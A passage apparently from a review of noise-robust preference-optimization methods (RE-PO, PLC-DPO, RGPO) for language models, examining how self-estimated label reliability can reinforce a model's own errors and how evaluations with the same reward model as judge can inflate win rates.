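The win rates in this section can't show whether, or how much, a method disregards minority preferences, because they all come from AI judges or reward models that apply one standard to everybody. Researchers could test this directly with MultiPref by setting aside some votes from annotators with low estimated reliability, then checking whether a model trained with reliability weights predicts those votes worse than one trained with ordinary DPO.

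### When the model confirms its own errors

RE-PO, PLC-DPO and the learned weights all use the model's current preferences to estimate which labels are reliable. If the model has learned something false, these methods treat correct labels as likely errors and reduce the influence that could have corrected the model. With RE-PO at η = 0.9 and βh = −5.5, a correct label moves the model about 3% as much as it would under DPO. The low w then reduces the annotator's estimated reliability, which weakens their other labels too. RGPO avoids this loop because it estimates reliability from votes alone, but it needs several votes on each pair.

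Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could trust the wrong labels if the starting model were badly misaligned. They started with instruction-tuned models and report no such failure. They also tested a small Qwen model, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct and then flipping some of them. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones.

PLC-DPO has more safeguards. It begins with ordinary DPO, introduces corrections gradually and applies them mainly where one state clearly dominates. The first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. Without the initial DPO phase and the confidence rule, the small Qwen model's average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, so early corrections can do harm. With 20% of labels flipped, the flip weight ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 73% of the time. It also predicted where a separate reward model would disagree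 with the original labels. But that reward model was the judge in most of the paper's experiments, so a correction that moved labels toward its rankings would raise the win rate whether or not people agreed with the new labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead judged responses to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO led ROPO by a quarter of a point.

The outer loop in Qu and colleagues' method rewards consistency, but a biased model can also be consistent. For example, a model that always picks the longer response will make the same choice however the prompt is reworded. The confidence threshold removes pairs that the model labels with low confidence, but it doesn't remove wrong labels that the model gives with high confidence.

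Random flips are an easy test for all of these methods. They leave most labels of every kind correct, so the model's early preferences are usually right and provide good evidence about which labels were flipped. But if annotators make systematic errors, such as failing to check arithmetic, the model learns the same errors, and the few correct labels then look like noise.
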